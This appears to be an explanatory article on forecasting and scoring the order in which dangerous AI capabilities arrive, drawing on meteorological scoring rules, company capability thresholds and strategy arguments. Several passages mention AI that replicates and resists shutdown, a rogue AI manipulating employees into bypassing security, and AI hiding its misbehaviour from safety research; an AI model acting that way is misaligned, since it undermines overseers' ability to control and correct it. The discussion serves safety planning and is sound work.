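# Forecasting and scoring the order in which dangerous AI capabilities appear

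## What a forecast of the order of capabilities is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may gain several abilities that could do great harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. These abilities need not arrive together, and an order forecast gives probabilities for the sequence in which they will arrive. More familiar AI forecasts put a date on a single milestone, and scoring an order forecast takes different arithmetic. Much of that arithmetic comes from meteorology, where people have worked since at least 1950 on how to score a statement like "70% chance of rain" once the day is over.

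### The capabilities and their thresholds

AI developers keep lists of the abilities that worry them most. The lists overlap without matching, but five entries appear on many of them:

- Help with biological and chemical weapons: a model gives people the knowledge or laboratory guidance to make a weapon they could not have made without it.
- Cyberattack: a model finds and exploits flaws in software, or runs a whole intrusion, with little or no human help.
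- Persuasion, which some developers call harmful manipulation: a model changes what people believe or do on a large scale, for instance during an election.
- Autonomous replication: a model copies itself, acquires the resources to keep running and resists shutdown.
- Automated AI research: a model does the work of AI researchers and so speeds up the development of better models, its own successors among them.

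According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, twelve companies had published safety policies about such abilities by December 2025. Deciding which abilities to include is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's term for automated AI research. OpenAI put autonomous replication on a second list, for abilities that need more study before they can be measured rigorously. It dropped persuasion from the framework, and a critic on the forum LessWrong wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they were "definitely not okay with" the change. OpenAI later brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and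 European law, but it describes its approach there as exploratory and suspects that monitoring after release will work better than testing before it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a full category for harmful manipulation.

Academic lists differ too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists deception, situational awareness and power seeking alongside autonomous replication, and adds that many more abilities could qualify. So the question "which dangerous capability comes first?" has no answer until the forecaster specifies which capabilities to compare.

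The forecaster also has to say what counts as having one. For that, developers use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a written description of an ability which, once a model has it, obliges a developer or government to act. Google arrives at its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and asking for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to get there. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. At the High threshold it must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold it must have them while the model is still in development, and until it has worked out what those safeguards are, it must halt further development. In slightly shortened form, its thresholds are these:

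| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone |
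| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The arrival of a capability is the date on which some model is first judged to have crossed a given threshold. That date depends on the threshold chosen, because the two columns can be years apart, and on its wording, which companies revise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. One revision clarified that, in the threshold for AI research, doubling the rate of progress means that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, which readers could have taken to mean that researchers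 become twice as productive. A model could plausibly double researchers' productivity well before it doubled the rate of progress, which might change the order. OpenAI's table may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. A forecast of the order therefore needs to name a version of each threshold as well as a capability.

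### Dates and order

A forecast can get the order of capabilities right even if its dates are wrong, and it can get the order wrong even if its dates are nearly right. Suppose one forecaster expects the biological threshold in 2028, the cyber threshold in 2029 and the self-improvement threshold in 2032, and a second expects each of them ten years later. They agree on the order but on none of the dates. If the three thresholds are reached in that order in the 2030s, the first forecaster's dates were wrong, and a score based only on dates will give no credit for the correct order.

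An order leaves out how far apart the capabilities appear. "Biology, then cyber" is true whether the two are a week or a decade apart, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone preparing for the second. Separate date forecasts for each capability are not enough to determine the order, which also depends on whether something that could delay one, such as a shortage of computing power, would delay the others too.

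### The forms an order forecast can take

The simplest forecast is a single ranking, such as biology first, cyber second and self-improvement third. It is easy to read but contains no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain of the order or thought biology and cyber were equally likely to come first.

Pair probabilities are more informative. A pair probability is the probability that one named capability arrives before another. Three capabilities make three pairs, four make six and five make ten. A forecaster can instead give the probability that each capability takes each place in the order, such as the chance that cyber comes first. With three capabilities, that makes a grid of nine numbers.

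The most complete kind of forecast gives a probability to every possible order. Three capabilities can arrive in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, four in 24, and the five on the list above in 120. Few people can estimate 120 separate probabilities, so this kind of forecast is practical only for short lists or when a computer model generates the probabilities.

An invented example shows how the forms relate. Let B, C and S stand for one fixed threshold each in biology, cyber and AI self-improvement. Assume that all three will arrive and that no two will arrive on the same day. A forecaster gives these probabilities:

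| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| BCS | 0.30 |
| BSC | 0.10 |
| CBS | 0.25 |
| CSB | 0.15 |
| SBC | 0.10 |
| SCB | 0.10 |

The numbers don't describe the real world, where the order is already partly settled in at least one case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Every other form follows from this table by addition. B comes first in the orders BCS and BSC, so the probability of first place for B is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. It comes second in CBS and SBC, which gives 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and third in CSB and SCB, which gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The same sums for C and S fill the grid:

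| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Each row adds up to 1, because every capability must land somewhere, and so does each column, because something must fill every place.

For the pair probabilities, one adds up the orders in which the first-named capability stands anywhere to the left of the second:

- B before C: BCS, BSC and SBC, or 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50.
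- B before S: BCS, BSC and CBS, or 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.65.
- C before S: BCS, CBS and CSB, or 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70.

The most likely order is BCS, and a forecaster who had to publish one ranking would probably publish that. But the ranking alone would not show that B is as likely to appear after C as before it, that the average place of C (1.80) is slightly earlier than that of B (1.85), or that the ranking has a 70% chance of being wrong somewhere.

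The shorter forms also lose information, each a different part. Moving 0.05 of probability from BSC to BCS, from CBS to CSB, and from SCB to SBC leaves the grid of places unchanged, but it raises the chance of B before C from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the chance of B before S from 0.65 to 0.60. Other adjustments change the places but leave all three pair probabilities the same. Two forecasters can therefore give identical answers on one form and different answers on another, so it matters which form a scorer asks for.

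### How to judge a forecast

In meteorology, verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists run, gives three main reasons for doing it: to monitor how accurate forecasts are, to find out what is going wrong with them, and to compare forecasting systems.

With probabilities, the comparison is less obvious than it sounds. If a forecaster gives B a 0.65 chance of arriving before S and S arrives first, the forecaster was not simply wrong, having allowed a 35% chance of exactly that. What a scorer can do is assign a penalty that depends on the probability and the outcome. The best-known penalty is the Brier score. Code the outcome y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, call the forecast probability p, and the score is

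(p − y)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The forecast of 0.65 scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 if B comes before S, and 0.65² = 0.4225 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

The error is squared because the plain distance between p and y would always reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Under plain distance, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.65 and reports 0.65 has an expected penalty of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. Reporting 1 instead brings a penalty of 0 with probability 0.65 and of 1 with probability 0.35, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.35.

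The Brier score removes the temptation. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.65 has an expected penalty of 0.2275 if they report it honestly, 0.25 if they hedge to 0.50, and 0.29 if they exaggerate to 0.90. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with making the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

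The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also a proper rule. It gives a much larger penalty than the Brier score to forecasters who all but rule out something that then occurs. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave each of them 0.65. Another gave nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001. The second forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.100 against 0.123) but the worse average logarithmic score (0.70 against 0.43, in natural logarithms). Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreements as unavoidable, because the true probabilities have the best expected score under every proper rule, but the ranking of imperfect forecasters depends on the rule. The scorer has to choose a rule that penalizes the errors that matter for the purpose, preferably before the results are in.

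A raw score is also weak evidence of ability, because some things are easy to predict. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, for example, will score very well. Meteorologists therefore compare forecasts with a reference forecast that needs no skill, usually the long-term average for the season or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Dangerous AI capabilities have no long-term average, because the sequence has never happened before, so the natural reference gives each order of B, C and S an equal chance of one sixth. Each capability then has a one-third chance of taking each place and a one-half chance of appearing before any given other.

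The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the reference forecast. For the Brier score the formula is

skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a Brier skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The equal-chances reference forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 for any pair, whichever capability comes first. A forecast of 0.65 that B comes before S therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.1225 ÷ 0.25 = 0.51 if B comes first and 1 − 0.4225 ÷ 0.25 = −0.69 if S does. Even if 0.65 is exactly the right probability, the expected skill is only 0.09. The skill scores for the two possible results differ by more than ten times that amount, which is why *Forecast verification* warns that the Brier skill score is unstable on small data sets.

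The same website describes the Brier skill score as not strictly proper, although the Brier score is. The skill score involves dividing by the reference forecast's score. If that score varies with the outcome, the division changes how much each outcome counts, and forecasters can improve their expected skill score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. For a single pair of capabilities, if the reference gives each order a 50% chance, the divisor is always 0.25, so forecasters still do best in expectation by reporting their true beliefs.

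### Why the methods come from meteorology

Weather services have both the data and the motive to verify their forecasts. They can issue a forecast every day and check it the next, so a single town supplies 365 tests a year. People also use the results to decide how to spend money. The review article *Forecast verification* (Casati, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) mentions modelling centres that use verification to choose upgrades and power companies that use it when deciding how much electricity to buy. The World Meteorological Organization has had a joint working group on forecast verification since 2003.

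Meteorologists also use different scores for different types of outcome. The Brier score suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain. The ranked probability score suits ordered categories, such as a cold, normal or warm season, or first, second and third place. It penalises probability more the further it lies from the outcome. The 2AFC score is the share of pairs of cases that the forecasts put in the right order, which makes it a natural candidate for questions about which capability came first.

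*Forecast verification* takes all its examples from weather but says that other fields can easily use its methods. Applying them to B, C and S is an illustration and does not reproduce a published study of AI capabilities. The formulas are easy to apply here, but daily weather forecasts can be tested 365 times a year, while B, C and S will each arrive only once.

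## Why the order matters for strategy

Forecasting the order in which dangerous capabilities appear is worthwhile only if someone would prepare differently because of the forecast. The main reason to think they would is that a capability that arrives early changes the conditions under which people deal with later ones. This argument is more than twenty years old and was first worked out for nanotechnology.

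### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), doubted that anyone could stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential. People violate bans, and for something like a destructive machine that copies itself, a single violation could be fatal. But Bostrom thought people could influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps their sequence. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

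Defences had to come first because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has since recorded the same view about AI, that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities have spread.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help design defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The same test can be applied to any two capabilities, A and B, by asking whether having A first would help more with B than having B first would help with A.

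Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, as well as whether it gets built. He is answering the common objection that steering technology is futile because every feasible technology gets built eventually. The forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes his answer from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### What an early arrival changes

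The order in which capabilities appear can change who holds power. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) considers what happens once AI can do the work of AI researchers. A company or country a few months ahead could soon have far more capable models than anyone else, and developers who raced ahead with little care would have an advantage. Anyone who then tried to regulate the next capability would face a different balance of power.

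The order in which capabilities appear can also change what tools defenders have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that predicts when and how malicious people might attack. If such forecasting matures before AI can help much with weapons, each level of that help is less dangerous than if defenders had to manage without the forecasting.

Political attention may also shift. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order on early government access to frontier models, and Anthropic called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic's stated reason was the prospect of AI that improves itself. Neither step can easily be credited to one capability, but a plan that assumed the government would be indifferent would already have needed revising.

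Finally, the order affects how much time institutions have to respond. Chan and colleagues point out that automated AI research could make other destructive capabilities arrive sooner, while institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's short commentary *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) predicts that AI no better than human experts will overwhelm existing institutions before superintelligence arrives, leaving them in poor shape to manage it. The commentary offers little evidence for this prediction, but it identifies a way one risk could worsen another, which a list of separate risks would miss.

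### Forethought's three paths

The fullest statement of the argument is *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It discusses how AI will first be "a big deal" and compares three hypothetical paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

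On the silent intelligence explosion path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, with the same institutions in charge. Forethought would therefore prioritize preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Work on most other problems could wait, because superintelligence could help with them later, provided the first such systems were safe and well directed.

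On the turbocharged economy path, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth across many industries before any intelligence explosion. People learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. Many workers lose their jobs, some owners become enormously rich, and governments struggle to keep up. By the time AGI arrives, different groups may hold power, and AI will be a much larger political issue. Priorities on this path include legal and technical rules for AI agents, and measures that keep power reasonably balanced and liberal governments effective.

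The epistemics first path begins with AI that changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If that goes well, decision-makers will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale cooperation may become possible. Forethought would lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination and put less effort into plans that depend on today's decision-making. If it goes badly, AI assistants will mislead their users, so finding ways to measure which tools people can trust would also be important.

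Forethought also argues that people can change the order by investing in one technology rather than another, or by speeding up the adoption of one and slowing that of another. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without the help that earlier AI could have given them. It therefore suggests speeding up useful applications that contribute little to superintelligence, such as coordination tools. This applies Bostrom's policy to AI applications instead of vaccines and nanotechnology.

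The article also claims that people today have a particular advantage in working on early changes, because these are easier to predict and nobody else will be around in time to shape them. Later problems will attract more people, and possibly huge amounts of AI labour. In a companion post, Lizka, one of the article's three writers, warns that most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless if earlier AI has already transformed the world.

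The three paths are illustrations, and Forethought is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. Forethought also considers the order in which AI transforms society, which can differ from the order in which capabilities arrive. A capability arrives when some model crosses a threshold, but a transformation also needs companies to build products and people to adopt them. Persuasive AI could cross its threshold before automated AI research does, but change society after it. A forecast of the order in which capabilities arrive therefore helps to choose between the paths, but doesn't settle which one the world is on.

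### Cyber, biology, replication and persuasion

Forethought compares whole futures. Published arguments about particular pairs of capabilities are less developed, and some of the consequences below are inferences from the sources' claims about each capability separately.

**Cyber before biology.** Karnofsky's main safeguards against biological misuse are a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests and secure storage of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Karnofsky also warns that AI with strong cyber abilities could help states steal model weights, and that one theft might make the next easier. We can infer from these two points that if strong cyber abilities arrive first, developers may have to protect the first biologically dangerous model from much better thieves.

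But cyber capabilities arriving first also has advantages. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, suggests that AI could greatly improve the world's computer security, especially if it can prove enough code secure. If defenders did this before AI reached the biological threshold, they would have better tools for guarding the weights by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software for finding flaws can also help attackers, so the benefit depends on who uses it first. The report also cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

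A pandemic could also do far more damage than a cyberattack. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, and trillions for a pandemic. Society would therefore probably do better to make its early mistakes in cyber, where it is more likely to recover. That advantage disappears if the first cyber attackers steal the model that later helps someone make a pathogen.

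**Autonomous replication before persuasion.** None of these sources compares this pair directly, so what follows is mostly inference. A model that can copy itself and find resources, but is poor at persuading people, would have to rely on hacked or rented computers. Carlsmith lists several things that would hinder it, including better computer security, AI that monitors for rogue activity, and competition from law-abiding AI for money and influence. An early escape might therefore be containable, and it might alarm governments enough to make them prepare.

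If persuasion comes first, a model that later learns to replicate could also recruit people. Karnofsky raises the possibility that a rogue AI would manipulate a developer's employees into bypassing security. It could presumably also manipulate outsiders who control money or computers. By this reasoning, replication first is the safer order, provided that early escapes can be contained. If they can't, copies of the model will still be running when persuasive abilities improve.

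**Persuasion before cyber or biology.** Karnofsky worries that if developers forbid political persuasion, the main users of persuasive AI will be people willing to break the rules or steal a model, which could tilt elections. He also sees a large advance in persuasion as a general warning sign of more extreme abilities to manipulate. These concerns suggest that if persuasive AI arrives first, it would damage the public debate needed to produce laws on cyber and biology.

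The same technology could improve that debate, as in the hopeful version of Forethought's epistemics-first path. A reader of Lizka's companion post replied that even accurate tools could be dangerous, because an authoritarian government that got them first could use its better insight to entrench itself. Lizka agreed that access matters as well as the type of tool. So an early persuasion capability could help or harm the response to cyber and biological threats, and we can't tell which from a forecast of the order alone.

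### Automated AI research before automated safety research

The most developed argument that order matters concerns whether a dangerous capability arrives before the protection from it. Suppose AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. Models would then improve about as much in one year as they otherwise would in ten, and nobody could check them at that pace. If safety research sped up first, researchers might solve important safety problems before they needed the solutions.

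Carlsmith describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI does research that produces still better AI. In the other, safe AI does research that makes the next generation safe. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly help with safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, Carlsmith would have them do so during this period, when each extra month would produce the most safety work. The sweet spot may not exist or last, and a model good enough to help with safety could probably speed up capabilities research too.

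There are reasons to expect the less safe order. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. One forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, tried to work out the order more systematically. The question was which areas of machine-learning research would first see a tenfold speed-up from AI. The forecaster rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to a speed-up, and blended these ratings with those of three AI models. Averaging the published ratings within each group gives this table:

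| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Labour rather than computing power as the bottleneck | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
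| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities areas would speed up first. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback but also need more computing power, which extra AI workers cannot supply. Most of the difference therefore comes from the smaller factors. Raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to about 5.4, with the other weights unchanged, would bring the two groups level.

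The scores behind the averages also overlap. Research on controlling untrusted AI (5.78) and testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93) both scored higher than improvements to the main stage of model training (5.37). Theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, scored lowest at 4.04.

The forecaster spent about a week on the analysis, was open about its uncertainty, and produced a ranking without probabilities. One commenter objected that capabilities research will also face a growing feedback problem, because testing whether a model can do weeks-long tasks takes weeks, while much safety research can use shorter tasks.

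Later experiments give some support to the hope for safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, beat ideas from experienced researchers, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents developed them on. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

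But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the agents had the clear feedback that safety research usually lacks. The experiment suggests that AI can take over some safety research early, but it doesn't show that AI can do the same for alignment theory. It also supports one of the forecaster's proposals for changing the order, which is to find measurable scores for more safety problems. The forecaster also proposed that companies use each new model on safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

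### Tripwires

An order forecast can guide preparation only if particular capabilities call for particular measures. Karnofsky's paper makes that connection with what he calls tripwires. A tripwire is a capability threshold for which he also sets out the danger and the protections against it. If those protections are not ready, the developer has to delay release or development. Karnofsky proposes six:

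| Tripwire capability | Main danger | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Guides a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out an attack | Reliable refusals and secure weights |
| Lifts a modest state weapons programme to the level of a team of top experts in 2023 | More states could develop such weapons in secret | The same protections, strong enough to resist states |
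| Lifts a modest state cyber programme to the level of the best intelligence services | Attacks on power and water, theft of secrets and models | A study of whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, then possibly protections that resist states |
| Greatly speeds up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Attackers find flaws faster than defenders can repair them | As in the row above |
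| Makes professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Skewed elections and, later, manipulated employees | A closer review, leading to strict limits or to wide access |
| Does the work of a top AI company's research teams, or greatly accelerates AI progress | Many new risks in quick succession | International coordination, weights secure against the best spies, and a plan for detecting and preventing rogue AI |

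A capability qualifies only if it might emerge fairly soon, could plausibly cause very large damage, and needs protections that are difficult to build. It should also be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test. The requirement about difficult protections matters most for the order. If a protection is cheap and quick, a developer can adopt it without knowing which capability will come first. Forecasts of the order are useful for protections that take years to build.

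Securing model weights helps against nearly every danger in the table, so it deserves early investment under almost any order. The exception is persuasion, where Karnofsky thinks the best response might be to let everyone use the model, so that rule-breakers gain no advantage. For automated AI research, he recommends preparing for a wide range of risks before a model reaches the tripwire, since there may be little time afterwards. He expects AI research to be automated before most other research, because developers are working hard on it, its experiments give fast results and it needs little physical work.

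There is now some evidence on whether tripwires lead to preparation. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026) that the company's biological threshold had pushed it to build strong defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. The work needed help from many departments, and he believes it would not have reached the same standard without the policy.

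The thresholds for more advanced weapons and for AI research worked less well. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then without something like a pause in development. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Karnofsky had led that change and was now defending it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If developers will not stop when they reach a tripwire, the protections have to be ready beforehand, so it is more important to forecast which protection they will need first.

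### A worked decision

Suppose a government is preparing defences against two AI capabilities, one in biology and one in cyber. It can finish one defence before the first capability arrives and the other before the second arrives. In this invented example, the biology capability causes 100 units of harm if it arrives before its defence is ready, and the cyber capability causes 60. A defence that is ready in time prevents all the harm. Let p be the probability that the biology capability arrives first.

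- If the government builds the biological defence first, it suffers harm only when cyber arrives first. The expected harm is 60 × (1 − p).
- If it builds the cyber defence first, it suffers harm only when biology arrives first. The expected harm is 100 × p.

If p is the probability that the biological capability arrives first, preparing for biology first is better when 60 × (1 − p) is less than 100 × p, or p > 0.375. The government should therefore start with biology even if cyber is somewhat more likely to arrive first, because a biological capability does more harm than a cyber one if the government is unprepared.

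The invented forecast in the previous section gave biology a 0.50 chance of arriving before cyber. Starting with biology then has an expected harm of 30, against 50 for starting with cyber. If new evidence lowers the probability to 0.40, the figures become 36 and 40, so biology should still go first. At 0.30 they are 42 and 30, so cyber should go first. A small error in the forecast matters only if it moves the probability across 0.375.

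That dividing line depends on how well the defences work. If the biological defence prevents only half the harm, biology does at least 50 units of harm whether it arrives first or second. The expected harm is then 50 + 60 × (1 − p) if the government starts with the biological defence and 50 + 50 × p if it starts with the cyber defence, so it should start with the biological defence only when p exceeds about 0.545. If p is 0.50, it should now build the cyber defence first. A planner therefore needs estimates of the harm each defence would prevent as well as a forecast of the order.

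### If the capabilities arrive together

The example assumes a useful gap between the two arrivals, which critics can reasonably doubt. Persuasion, virus design and AI research may all depend on the same general ability, and none of them requires an AI far beyond the best humans. If that ability improves steadily, models could go from occasional to reliable success at all of them within a short period. Forecasters would then be ranking events that happen at almost the same time.

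The objection is partly right. Suppose dangerous cyber capabilities appear when a general ability reaches 100 points, and dangerous biology capabilities appear when it reaches 110. If the ability rises by 10 points a year, biology follows cyber by a year. If automating AI research triples the rate of progress between the two, the gap shrinks to four months. When capabilities depend on one shared ability, their order stays the same and might even be easier to predict than their dates, but there can be too little time between them to use the information.

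The worked decision can include this possibility. Let s be the probability that the arrivals are so close together that the second defence is not ready either, and let p now be the probability that biology comes first if there is a useful gap. When the arrivals are close, starting with biology leaves 60 units of harm and starting with cyber leaves 100. Biology should then go first if

p > (60 − 100s) ÷ (160 × (1 − s))

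The dividing line falls from 0.375 to about 0.31 when s is 0.2, and to 0.125 when s is 0.5. Once s reaches 0.6, the government should start with biology regardless of the order forecast. So the critics are right that forecasts of the order lose their value if near-simultaneous arrival is likely enough, but a modest chance of it only moves the dividing line.

Dangerous capabilities may also appear at different times, because their thresholds demand different levels of performance. Some depend on laboratory work or on how people respond, so a general gain in reasoning may not improve them all equally. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although the two thresholds belong to different companies and are set at different levels.

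Someone could also accept that the gaps exist but doubt that they help. If automated AI research comes late, for example, people will have longer to study persuasive AI, but persuasive AI will also have had longer to improve. This is a good reason not to treat every delay as a gain, and it means the last capability to arrive matters as well as the first.

### If only the most advanced systems matter

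Others may say that the largest dangers come from AGI and what follows it, so people should focus on those and ignore earlier changes. Forethought replies that this amounts to a bet on something close to the silent intelligence explosion. The bet could be a good one if AI progresses too quickly to change the world before AGI, or if people who worry about AI today could do an unusual amount of good on that path because nobody else would be focused on it.

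Forethought finds neither reason very convincing. Existing systems already seem close to causing important changes, technology rarely advances in large jumps, and adoption can be swift once a product is good enough. Forethought's reply about influence is weaker. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a slower transition gives institutions more warning and more AI help, especially with problems that nearly everyone wants to solve, catastrophic risks above all. If so, an extra researcher may well do more good in the sudden scenario. Forethought accepts that work on the sudden scenario could have more effect if it is neglected, but doubts that people are well placed to help there in practice.

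Some problems also can't wait for a superintelligence to solve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes among these the challenges that arise early and those that can only be addressed early. An AI-assisted pandemic before AGI would be an early challenge, and no later system could undo the deaths.

The order of one pair of capabilities matters even to someone planning for the silent path. Forethought's priority on that path is to prepare to automate safety research, and that preparation will do the most good if AI can speed up safety work before it speeds up everything else.

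## Deciding when a capability has arrived

Scoring a forecast of the order in which dangerous capabilities appear requires an arrival date for each one. The closest thing to an instrument reading is an announcement by the company that built the model, usually in a system card, the report on testing and safety published with a new model. The same company wrote the threshold for the capability and ran most of the tests, so the date depends on how it worded the threshold and how cautious it is, as well as on the model.

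### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported in 2025 that their models had crossed or nearly crossed capability thresholds. The table paraphrases the lowest threshold each company had in each field that autumn. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making or obtaining weapons and using them | Enough help for groups with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
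| Cyber | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| Persuasion | None | None | Changes beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm |
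| Autonomous replication | On a list for further research | A checkpoint for general autonomy | No threshold of its own |

The biology thresholds are the most alike, but they still differ. OpenAI and Anthropic both consider how much a model helps someone with basic technical training. Google considers the resulting harm, which also depends on how many people would try and how good the defences are. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's.

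In AI research the companies measure different things: how useful the model is as an assistant, whether it can replace a junior employee, and how fast the whole field moves.

One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to sustain a fivefold pace of progress for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and using it can date the capability's arrival too late. If the pace began in March and lasted until August, nobody could confirm the crossing until August, so August would be the arrival date even though the capability had been there since March.

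### Who decides

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote in these decisions.

Even the internal arrangements can be hard to follow from outside. Constantin, in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

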